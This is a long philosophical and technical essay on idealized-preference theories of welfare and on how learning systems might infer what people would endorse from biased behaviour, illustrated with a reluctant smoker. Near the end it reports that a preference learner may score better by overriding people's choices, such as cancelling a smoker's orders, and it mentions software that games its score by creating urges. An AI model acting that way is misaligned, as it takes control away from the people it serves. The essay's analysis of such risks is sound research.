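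The idea is older than the debate about second-order desires. In the nineteenth century Henry Sidgwick suggested that a person's good is what they would desire now if they accurately foresaw, and vividly imagined, the consequences of every course open to them. Part of the appeal of this account is that it relies only on facts, including facts about what the person would want under certain conditions, and not on judgements of value. But Sidgwick went on to reject it, as Parfit (1984) points out in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. He thought that even a fully informed person might have irrational desires, so he also required the desires to be in harmony with reason. Later theorists have mostly tried either to do without that requirement or to explain what it involves.

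### Facts, careful reasoning and a calm mood

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or be produced by it, and irrational if the treatment would extinguish it. The relevant facts are those supported by the science of the day and by publicly available evidence. Nobody may praise, scold or reward the person during the treatment, because any change has to come from facts and logic alone.

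Brandt relied on the psychology of conditioning. Someone who has learned to associate a thing with pleasure may want it less after repeatedly associating it with its real consequences. Brandt expected this process to remove desires that rest on false beliefs, that people have picked up from those around them, or that they have generalized from an unusual experience. A teenager who wants to smoke because an admired cousin does might lose the desire this way.

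The reluctant smoker is a harder case. Suppose this smoker spends ten minutes every evening picturing damaged lungs, the money spent and the relief of being free of the habit. The wish to quit would survive, but so might the craving if, as Robinson and Berridge argue, it comes from a lasting change in the brain. Brandt accepted that a desire is not irrational if it cannot be extinguished in this way. Both desires might therefore pass his test, and the test does not depend on which one the smoker wants to have.

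John Harsanyi's version deals with the craving more directly. His essay "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), distinguishes manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The reluctant smoker's order at eleven at night, during a craving, shows a manifest preference. After a good night's sleep, and knowing the facts, the smoker would probably prefer not to have ordered.

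Brandt tests whether facts can remove the craving, while Harsanyi asks what the person would choose in a state where it no longer distorts the choice. Harsanyi's approach gives a clearer answer, but it relies heavily on the idea of a suitable state of mind, which some critics think assumes the answer in advance. Someone without a craving can also easily turn down a cigarette, so that person's choice may be bad advice for someone who has one.

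Harsanyi held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for that person, but he excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from his measure of social utility. If the smoker lights up on the balcony partly because the smoke annoys a neighbour, that spite could survive any amount of information and careful thought. Harsanyi would still give it no weight, arguing that the hostile part of someone's personality has no claim to consideration in a moral community. That may well be right, but it is a moral rule about which wishes to serve and does not follow from the idealization. Parfit imagines someone who, knowing all the alternatives, would most prefer a life of secretly causing other people as much pain as possible. Harsanyi's rule would stop society from helping this person live that way, but it would not show that he truly prefers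 something else.

### The exemplar and the adviser

David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. He gives the example of a thoughtful addict who desires his high but wishes he didn't. The addict does not desire an ordinary, sober state of mind, but he desires to desire it, so he values sobriety rather than the high.

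Imaginative acquaintance is more than information. A smoker may know the statistics on emphysema without ever having pictured what it would be like to stop for breath halfway up the stairs. Acquaintance also has to cover the attractions, such as the cigarette after dinner. Lewis writes of what "we" would value, and leaves open how large a group that is, but for one person the schema is:

Lewis holds that something is a value for a person if and only if that person would desire to desire it, given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it.

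After imagining both kinds of life, the reluctant smoker would presumably desire to desire a life without cigarettes. The contented smoker might not.

In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, flawless reasoning about means and ends, and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. Railton's standard is what A+ would want A to want.

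Railton holds that X is good for a person, A, if and only if A+, a fully informed and rational version of A, would want A to want or seek X, supposing A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of him, knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help. He would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, or at least to drink them. Railton adds that they are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, which Lonnie-Plus knows, and not because Lonnie-Plus favours them.

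The standard is what A+ wants for A, not for himself, because the two may need different things. For example, A+ already has all the information and wants no more, but he might well want A to seek more. This makes A+ an adviser, whereas an exemplar is an improved self whose own desires the actual person should copy. Michael Smith (1989) gives an exemplar theory in a paper written for the same symposium as Lewis's and with the same title, though his theory concerns what is right, not what is good for someone. It holds that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with the correct principles of reason.

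For someone addicted to heroin, the difference between copying an ideal self and following its advice can decide whether they live. A perfectly informed and rational self with no craving would not want the drug. Someone who copied that self would stop tonight, and might relapse in a month with a lower tolerance and die of their usual dose. An adviser who knew that this person was unlikely to stay off heroin might want them to have a clean supply of known strength, a sterile needle and a place in a treatment programme. The adviser can recommend all this without wanting the drug. In "Internal Reasons" (1995), Smith himself came to prefer the advice model, and he illustrated it with Watson's example of an angry squash player who has just lost a match. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand, but as he is, he might hit his opponent if he got that close, so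 he had better leave the court.

Lewis's ideal self is not a simple exemplar, since Lewis asks about second-order desires and not about what the ideal self is moved to do. But his schema still doesn't account for the difference between the person who imagines and the person who has to act. An addict who imagined everything fully would desire to desire sobriety, but probably not a clean supply. Lewis could reply that the clean supply is a means to staying alive, which the addict does value. He would be right, but only because of facts about the addict's tolerance and chances of quitting, which Railton's definition includes and Lewis's doesn't mention. Similarly, by Lewis's test the reluctant smoker values a life without cigarettes, while by Railton's, the better choice might be nicotine patches this week and a date for quitting after a stressful month at work.

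Railton also disagrees with Harsanyi's treatment of unpleasant preferences, at least as an account of what is good for a person. He allows that some people may be made so that they need "not-very-appetizing things" to flourish. He would rather call such things morally bad than deny that they could be good for anyone. This separates what is in a person's interest from whether others should help promote it. A learner needs to make the same distinction. It could conclude that spite is part of what the balcony smoker wants and still refuse to help him act on it.

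### Adding up desires or judging a life

Idealized people still have many desires, and a theory has to combine them. The obvious way is to add them up, giving each satisfied desire a positive score and each frustrated one a negative score according to its strength. Parfit calls these theories summative and argues against them with a thought experiment about an imaginary drug.

Someone proposes to make your life better by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, so you can always avoid this pain. The injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and you will otherwise spend your days as you do now.

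Suppose, with invented numbers, that each satisfied morning desire scores 10, that the nuisance of carrying supplies costs 1 a day, and that the frustrated wish not to be an addict costs 500 in all. After n mornings, the total is:

10n − n − 500 = 9n − 500

The total is positive from the fifty-sixth morning onwards, so on a summative theory the injection has improved your life. Parfit finds this implausible, since the drug has only created a desire and then satisfied it. Better information would not help, because you already know everything relevant about the drug. Software that scores itself by the number of urges it satisfies could likewise raise its score by creating more of them.

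Parfit shows that we can't ignore every desire a person would prefer not to have, as the simplest form of the endorsement standard seems to require. A person in great pain strongly wants to be out of that state, and would prefer not to have this desire, because without it the state would not be painful. If unwanted desires didn't count, the pain would not be bad for the person, which is absurd.

Frankfurt's distinction suggests a better fix: a theory might ignore only the desires that people don't want to act on. A patient in pain wants to act on the desire for relief, even though they would rather not have it, whereas the unwilling addict does not want to act on his craving. This handles the pain but brings back the problem of the drug. In Parfit's case, you have every reason to want to act on the morning desire, since the injection does no harm and going without would hurt. The desire would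 therefore count, and the total would grow as before.

Parfit's own solution is to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole, instead of adding up every desire. In the addiction example, you would prefer not to become addicted, and afterwards you would prefer to be cured. Your desires for the drug each morning get no further weight, because you took them into account in forming the global preference. Similarly, a person who smokes fifteen cigarettes a day for forty years satisfies about 219,000 desires to smoke, but on the global view, what matters is whether they would prefer that life to one without cigarettes.

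In the drug case, you prefer the life without the drug whether or not you get the injection. Other choices can change the preferences people would use to judge them. Parfit considers someone choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, who would be glad of either choice afterwards. In such cases he compares how strong the preferences would be. If the person would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed in, staying in is better. This comparison also gives an answer for the contented smoker, but it favours whichever life the person would be most enthusiastic about while living it, and a drug might make someone very enthusiastic about a life spent taking it.

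### Rules for reflection

Most of these theories cover what the idealized person would know in more detail than how they would resolve a conflict between their preferences. Robert Nozick came closer to describing the process in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), where he proposed 23 constraints on rational preferences. They include the usual consistency conditions of decision theory, such as not preferring smoking to chewing gum, gum to nothing, and nothing to smoking.

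Nozick's constraints go further. He requires a person who prefers one thing to another to have a reason for the preference, to have a reason for preferring to have it, or to be willing to reverse it for a small gain. Someone who smokes one brand for no reason but would switch for a discount passes this test. The contented smoker, who would turn down a pill that made quitting easy, needs a reason, such as enjoying the cigarettes or liking the person that smoking helps them to be. Nozick also wants a person's preferences to be stable when they learn what caused them. If a smoker learned that tobacco companies had paid to put cigarettes in the films they watched as a child, and this made them want to lose the taste for smoking, the preference would fail this test.

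A list like this is more useful for finding faults in a set of preferences than for choosing how to fix them. The reluctant smoker could remove the conflict by losing the desire to smoke or by no longer minding it, and consistency alone gives no reason to prefer either.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes making a superintelligent machine act on what people would endorse under better conditions. He introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls the choice Fred would have made his volition, as opposed to his decision, and calls working it out extrapolation.

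The proposal is for the machine to act on what humanity would wish under several improvements:

- **Knew more.** Fred learns where the diamond is, or the smoker learns what cigarettes do.
- **Thought faster.** This also covers thinking better. With an extra week to consider the matter, the smoker might see a way to quit that they had missed.
- **Were more the people we wished we were.** This covers second-order desires, since "we may want things we don't want to want". The reluctant smoker wishes to be someone without the craving, so the extrapolation removes or weakens it.
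- **Had grown up farther together.** People form their views in company, so the machine should model how they would influence one another, and not how each would develop alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky illustrates the third improvement with another version of Fred, who decides to murder a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but in fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Unlike Harsanyi, Yudkowsky bases this conclusion on Fred's own wish to be better, so the argument would not work for a murderer who had no such wish. Yudkowsky adds that he would not help with the murder in any case, because of his own ethics.

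The machine also has to extrapolate people as they would wish it to. Before working out what follows from one of Fred's desires, it checks whether Fred wants that desire included. For the reluctant smoker, this means asking whether the craving should count. Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, says that greater self-knowledge should bring some increase in self-control, but concedes that this raises further questions about which parts of the self should control the others. Extra computing power does not settle those questions, which are much the same as the one Watson put to Frankfurt.

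The word "coherent" refers to agreement between people. The machine is supposed to act only where their extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, while their tastes in pizza toppings would still differ. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60%, so agreement is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky thought the machine should choose a few general background rules and not manage the details of people's lives, so it might not intervene in one smoker's evening at all.

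Three of Yudkowsky's measures would also be useful to more modest systems. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolation is, as when a smoker might or might not want to quit by next year. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when the smoker resents having no cigarettes and regrets smoking them. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Yudkowsky wanted all three to count more heavily against steering people towards something than against stopping something they would regret. If the result was too chaotic, he wanted the machine to call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Later in the same paper, he decided that his detailed rules about influence should only be possible later additions, because they might make a flawed first design too hard to replace.

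Yudkowsky also warned against applying the idea in ordinary life. He argued that a helpful friend should not extrapolate beyond what Fred would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering with others in the name of helping them. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky made an exception for a genie powerful enough to grant a fatal wish. A shopping assistant is much more like the friend, because it can foresee little and most of its orders could do little damage. Even for superintelligence, Arbital describes coherent extrapolated volition as too complicated and risky for a first attempt, and recommends starting with a machine that performs limited tasks.

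### What a learner would need to know

Each version requires different information about the reluctant smoker.

| Version | What counts | What a learner needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Desires that survive vivid, repeated exposure to the facts | The facts, and how each desire would respond to them |
| Harsanyi | Preferences formed with full information, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind | The smoker's false beliefs and errors, how moods affect their choices, and which of their preferences are hostile to others |
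| Lewis | What the smoker would desire to desire after imagining it fully | What smoking and not smoking would be like for this person, and which desires they would then want |
| Railton | What a fully informed self would want the actual smoker to seek | The smoker's body, history and circumstances, and the likely result of each option |
| Parfit | Preferences about life as a whole | How each life would go, and how strongly the smoker would prefer it from within each one |
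| Nozick | Preferences that meet his constraints | The reasons for the smoker's preferences and their causes |
| Yudkowsky | What the smoker would want after learning, thinking and growing, where others' wishes agree | A detailed model of the smoker's mind, and of everyone else's |

A record of cigarette orders contains very little information about what a person would endorse with better information and more thought. But Railton gives a reason to think that behaviour is sometimes good evidence of a person's interests. In his example, Lonnie is ill and dehydrated, and buys some 7-Up because it looks familiar. He drinks several bottles and feels better. After a few more trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, without ever learning about dehydration. Railton thinks that such trial and error often brings people's wants closer to their interests, and he expects people to judge their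 own interests better than outsiders ordinarily do. He also says that the process becomes less reliable as the link between an action and its results becomes less direct. Smoking is therefore close to the worst case, since the reward comes within seconds and the gravest harm after decades. A learner could reasonably trust someone's usual choice of stomach remedy more than their usual choice of cigarettes.

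Interviews would fill some of the gaps, but Railton warns that giving people the knowledge and abilities the idealization requires may change the interests being measured, and that merely reflecting on a preference tends to affect it. For example, a reluctant smoker who spends an hour describing an ideal cigarette to a researcher may want one afterward.

The learner can still aim for idealized endorsement without knowing what the person would endorse. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses Nick Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to realize whatever values are described in a sealed envelope. The goal stays the same as the machine revises its beliefs about what those values are. In the meantime, the machine has little incentive to harm people, because the values probably forbid it. A shopping assistant could likewise assign probabilities to what the smoker would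 endorse with better information and more thought.

The rule for restocking cigarettes could then stay the same, with p as the probability that the smoker would reject the craving under better conditions. But p depends on which conditions the designer chooses. The same smoker might have a p of 0.5 on Brandt's test, because the craving could well persist after the smoker learned the facts, and 0.9 on Harsanyi's, because the craving would have no influence in a calm mood. More data about the smoker would improve either estimate, but the designer would still have to choose between the tests.

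## Inferring endorsed preferences from behaviour

A learner needs a model of bias to infer from behaviour alone what a smoker would endorse. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built one that allows for temptation. They considered someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and pointed out that a learner might predict this person's behaviour very well without finding out what the person values.

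### Allowing for temptation

Their learner starts from the usual choice rule, in which every departure from the best option is random. Evans and colleagues added a systematic departure called hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to whatever comes soon. An outcome d days away counts for only a fraction of its full utility:

weight = 1 / (1 + kd)

Here k measures how strongly the person discounts the future. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow counts for $55 today, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts for about $3.44 and $100 in 30 days for about $3.23, so when choosing a month ahead, the same person prefers to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

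Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cigarette gives 10 units of pleasure at once and does 16 units of harm a day later. With a discount rate of k = 1, a smoker who can have the cigarette now values it at 10 − 16/2 = 2, and smokes it. A day earlier, the same smoker values it at 10/2 − 16/3, or about −0.3, and would rather not have it. Without discounting, it is worth 10 − 16 = −6. Evans and colleagues treat this undiscounted utility as what the person values, so a learner built this way can conclude that someone who smokes at every opportunity does not value smoking.

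People also differ in how well they foresee their own changes of mind. A naive planner assumes that their future self will see things as they do now, while a sophisticated planner expects to be tempted. In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop, except when the doughnuts are close. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and eats there instead. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to avoid it. Similarly, a naive smoker might buy a packet on Monday to save for the weekend, while a sophisticated one might go to a party without any money for cigarettes.

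The learner does not know in advance which kind of person it is observing. It considers many possible people, each with their own utilities, beliefs, discount rate, type of planning and degree of randomness, and asks how likely each would be to act as observed:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

Alice's behaviour implies that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. Beliefs complicate the inference. If there is a closed noodle shop on Beth's route, she may have gone that way because she wanted noodles and thought the shop was open.

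In another test, the learner is given three episodes in which the same person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. It still assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, because on the way there the person took the same detour as Beth, which someone who preferred doughnuts would have had little reason to do. The probability is higher still if the learner starts with a lower prior probability of erratic choices. A learner that does not account for temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise.

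Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge similar episodes. A group of 120, who had already seen evidence that the person liked the café, gave their highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth was avoiding it. Another 71 people saw one episode without that background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the learner's three most likely explanations matched theirs. In the case with three episodes, 54% of 50 people thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this is compatible with an even split.

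These experiments show that the learner's inferences somewhat resemble an onlooker's. They can't show that those inferences are right about what anyone values, because Alice and Beth were figures on a grid with no views of their own to check. Evans and colleagues acknowledged the problem and listed finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for further work.

### What an attempt to quit can show

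A longer record of smoking may not help a learner tell whether a smoker values smoking or values abstaining but is tempted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both hypotheses predict the person will smoke on 95% of days. Each then gives thirty days of smoking in a row a probability of about 0.21. If the odds between the hypotheses were 1:1 at the start, they are still 1:1 after the month, and would be after ten years. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post, makes the general point that the relative probability of two hypotheses never changes if they always make the same predictions.

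Suppose the smoker tries to quit. The probability of an attempt in any given month is 0.02 if they value smoking and 0.20 if they value abstaining. A single attempt moves the odds that they value abstaining to 10:1, a probability of about 0.91, even if they relapse within days. A month without an attempt multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, so it would take nearly a year without another attempt to cancel the effect of one. Under the earlier rule, a learner with odds of 10:1 should restock cigarettes only if withholding them from someone who values smoking would do more than ten times as much harm as supplying them to someone who values abstaining.

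Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) prove a related result about impatience in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They study people who discount everything in the future by one factor and each period of delay by another. Whatever values an economist assumes for the two factors, some set of utilities explains the person's choices exactly. Further assumptions, such as that some circumstances affect only future payoffs, can usually narrow the factors down. Even then, economists can estimate the product of the factors much more precisely than either one. Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for reversals of preference, and suggest that people's willingness to restrict their own future options may be more promising evidence. For example, a smoker might ask a friend to keep their cigarettes, or pay a deposit that they will lose if they smoke.

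Suppose a smoker gives delayed harm half its full weight when deciding whether to light a cigarette. A cigarette with 10 units of pleasure and 16 of delayed harm is then worth 2 to the smoker, the same as one with 2 units of pleasure and no harm. The smoker would be equally likely to light either, although without discounting the first is worth −6 and the second is still worth 2. A choice made a day ahead is useful evidence because the smoker would then turn down the harmful cigarette and accept the harmless one.

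In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that even unlimited observation of a hyperbolic discounter in a given environment usually leaves too much uncertainty about their utilities to work out what they should do if they discounted the future consistently.

Skalse and Abate also ask which of the person's plans is better. In their example, joining a gym costs 1 unit, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefits are worth 30 at the step after that. With k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 in advance, so a naive person joins. Once there, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and go home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins, while a resolute one joins and exercises as planned. Skalse and Abate say there is no longer an unambiguous answer to which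 plan is best. Someone who favours the resolute plan gives the earlier valuation more weight than the later one, and the person's behaviour does not show which valuation should count for more.

### Whose reward is the person's?

A theory with two coexisting systems avoids having to choose between earlier and later selves. In the version that Peysakhovich (2019) proposes in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, System 1 is fast and automatic, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. For a person on a diet, a doughnut is worth 1 to System 1 and −1 to System 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 to System 1 and 1 to System 2. Resisting System 1 takes effort, which costs ψ times the reward that System 1 misses. The person chooses whichever option gives System 2 the most after subtracting this cost:

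- Doughnut: −1
- Kale: 1 − ψ

The person therefore drinks the kale smoothie if ψ is no more than 2. If they are choosing today what to have tomorrow, resisting the doughnut is easier, because System 1 discounts the future more heavily than System 2. With the discount factors that Peysakhovich uses in his simulations, 0.6 for System 1 and 0.99 for System 2, the person chooses the smoothie if ψ is no more than 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 will eat a doughnut today and order the smoothie for tomorrow.

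In the model, the way a friend helps also matters. If the friend puts both the smoothie and the doughnut in front of this person and makes them drink the smoothie, the result is worth 1 − 3 = −2, which is worse than the doughnut. If the friend removes the doughnut, there is nothing to resist and the smoothie is worth 1. By contrast, hiding the cigarettes did not help the smoker in the example of Jeffrey's theory, because abstaining was miserable as long as the craving lasted. A learner would need to determine whether removing the tempting object also removes the person's temptation.

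Peysakhovich simulated people of this kind moving around a grid that contained a doughnut and a kale smoothie. They often walked around the doughnut to reach the smoothie, but ate the doughnut if they started close to it. A learner that assumed they were rational inferred that they liked doughnuts, and might therefore have offered them more. Learners with the correct two-system model inferred that only System 1 liked doughnuts. A learner that wrongly assumed System 1 did not foresee System 2's restraint also drew the wrong conclusion, but one that made the opposite mistake still got the order of preferences right.

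Peysakhovich explicitly assumes that System 2's utility is the person's true utility, because he needs this assumption to say which outcome is better for the person. Although the assumption is easy to accept for someone on a diet, a system's goals are not the person's own just because the system is slow and deliberate, any more than a desire has authority in Frankfurt's theory just because it is of a higher order. A smoker's System 2 might enforce a rule from a puritanical upbringing that the smoker would like to be free of, or it might plan a holiday around places where smoking is allowed. The contented smoker approves of a pleasure that the model would probably assign to System 1, so a learner that counted only System 2 could end up trying to get them to quit.

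*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) applies the idea to recommender systems. In its model, System 2 decides whether to start watching or listening to something, and System 1 decides how long to continue. The recommender benefits from long sessions, so it favours whatever holds System 1's attention. Suppose tempting videos keep a user watching for thirty minutes and useful ones for ten. A user who always accepts the useful videos has to accept the tempting ones less than a third of the time to teach the recommender to offer the useful ones. The user's willpower affects what the recommender learns as well as what the user watches, and users with the least self-control will have the most trouble correcting it.

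### When the learner's assumptions are wrong

Steinhardt and Evans warn that a learner can make serious mistakes about values if its model of the person is even slightly wrong. The model may be wrong about what the person can do, knows or is planning. For example, someone who walks to a café and finds it closed may look like someone who wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. Similarly, a smoker who switches to a "light" brand because they mistakenly believe it is safer may look like someone who prefers the taste.

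They illustrate the problem with a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A rational person would either do it on the first day or not at all. After six days of delay, a learner that assumes rationality with some random error assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the paper. When the person finally writes it, the learner attributes the whole sequence to random error and returns to roughly its initial estimate. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the person not caring. By the same reasoning, the first learner would treat a smoker's repeated postponement of quitting as evidence that the smoker did not want to quit.

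Better predictions don't necessarily correct the error. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A learner that models this person as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A more accurate model of the person's goal could easily predict fewer days correctly if it got a few details wrong. Likewise, a learner that always predicts smoking will be right almost every day about a smoker who is working up to quitting for good.

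Steinhardt and Evans add that companies usually have short records of many people, rather than the long records that would reveal each person's plans. Even long records have systematic gaps. A shopping assistant may see every cigarette order but miss the nicotine patches bought at a pharmacy. One remedy they mention is to identify the predictions most closely tied to the person's values and concentrate on getting those right. For a smoker, these might include predictions about commitments and attempts to quit, but a designer needs some idea of which actions reveal the person's values to select them.

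### Why a simplicity rule does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring simplicity will not separate a person's values from their biases. They divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all the person's good sense and biases. A learner observes only the behaviour that the two produce together, and many different pairs produce the same behaviour.

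Suppose a learner knows exactly what a reluctant smoker would do in every situation, including when the smoker would buy cigarettes, throw them away, try to quit and relapse. All five of these explanations fit that behaviour perfectly.

| Explanation | What the smoker values | How the smoker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Mostly health and being free of the habit | Fairly well, but gives in to cravings |
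| Indifferent | Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores values |
| Fully rational | Doing exactly what they do in each situation | Perfectly |
| Fully anti-rational | Not doing what they do in each situation | By always picking the worst option |
| Reversed | The opposite of the sensible explanation | By pursuing the opposite of what they value, with the same lapses |

More observation would not help, because the learner already knows everything about the smoker's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure how simple each explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so a program for an explanation becomes a program for the behaviour with one short added instruction, to apply the planner to the values. The program for an explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for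 the behaviour.

The indifferent, fully rational and fully anti-rational explanations come very close to that limit. A programmer can write each one by adding a line or two to the description of the behaviour, such as "do this whatever you value" or "value doing this, and choose what you value most". The reversed explanation is about as short as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs, one to the values and one to the planner. We therefore can't distinguish the smoker's values from their exact opposite by choosing the simpler explanation.

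The sensible explanation is probably longer than the first three alternatives, because it has to describe the person's errors in great detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. They also note that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could invent a language that made the sensible explanation the shortest, but the result holds in languages that express basic operations briefly. They argue that it would also hold if the measure included running time, or if the values and the planner had to be about equally complex.

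People judge each other's wants and weaknesses all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, which people did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They compare the problem to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Evans and colleagues' learner also relies on such assumptions. It assigned the café a probability of 0.59 because its designers had designed it to allow for people who gave in to temptation, but not for people who always pursued the opposite of what they valued.

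Looking inside the person's head might provide some of the missing information. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who stays in the game with a strong hand. She may want to win money, or to flatter an attractive opponent by losing to him. She seems to want the money if she works out her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when it is high, but she seems to want him to win if she judges that chance from his manner and stays in when it is low. An observer can tell this only if they know what the steps in her reasoning refer to, and nobody has labelled the corresponding parts of a smoker's brain.

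### A bias is a departure from a standard

A smoker throws away their cigarettes every morning and buys more every night. One designer might say that the smoker values abstaining but is biased towards immediate pleasure, so the evening purchase is the lapse. Another might say that the smoker values smoking but tends to feel exaggerated guilt, so the lapse is throwing the cigarettes away. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, including the attempts to quit, so the behaviour alone cannot show which preference the smoker endorses. In the earlier example, an attempt to quit moved the odds to 10:1 only because the alternative was a smoker who valued smoking and rarely felt guilty. If the alternative had been a smoker who valued smoking and was prone to guilt, the attempt might have left the odds at 1:1.

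Calling either action a bias assumes which attitude represents the person. If a designer uses hyperbolic discounting as the bias model and then reports that the smoker "really" values abstaining, much of that conclusion comes from the decision to count discounting as an error. Harsanyi's calm state of mind and Peysakhovich's System 2 involve similar assumptions. So the designer has to supply the endorsement standard, because a learner can't discover it in behaviour. Behaviour can still be good evidence of who then meets that standard. For example, a designer who decides that people's considered commitments have authority can sensibly use attempts to quit to estimate which smokers have made such a commitment.

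*Recommended Selves* (2026) describes the same difficulty for recommender systems, whose users may watch the same videos but disagree about which are a waste of time. The paper cites Sen's argument that inferring preferences requires other sources of information, "including introspection and discussion". A designer could get such information by asking the smokers, but would be making a normative assumption by giving their answers more weight than their purchases.

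A learner that has settled on a bias model may also have an incentive to take control of a person's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner that models a person as irrational can often score higher on its own measure of the person's values by overriding their choices. They try to define overriding as putting people in situations where their behaviour serves their values badly, but this definition also counts failing to make someone perfectly rational as overriding them. They admit that their theory does not yet include self-determination. A shopping assistant that inferred that a smoker valued abstaining might therefore cancel every cigarette order, and its model would include no penalty for the smoker's loss of control.

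### Progress in learning from biased people

Since 2025 researchers have made bias models work in more realistic settings. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer what drivers tend to overlook from how they drive. A driver from southern California, for example, may pay little attention to ice. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits of attention and tried to infer those habits from 125 short journeys by each driver. They estimated the tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than the tendency to ignore parked cars, because hitting a parked car is so bad that drivers plan to avoid it whatever their habits. They then extended the method to simulated drivers in real road scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo.

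This is a large advance on the example of two people walking to lunch. But the researchers gave the learner the drivers' goals, such as arriving without a crash, and used it to infer only their biases. Some other methods estimate goals and biases together. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one that infers both a person's rewards and how much effort it takes them to attend to information. It can separate the two because it assumes that the planner makes the best use of limited attention.

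Work on chatbots has moved from a single bias model for everyone to an assessment of each judgement. When companies train a chatbot on people's choices between answers, they usually assume that all the choices are equally reliable, which amounts to using the same β throughout. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead have a language model estimate the probability D that a bias influenced a particular choice. They then calculate β from that estimate:

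β = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(θ − D)))

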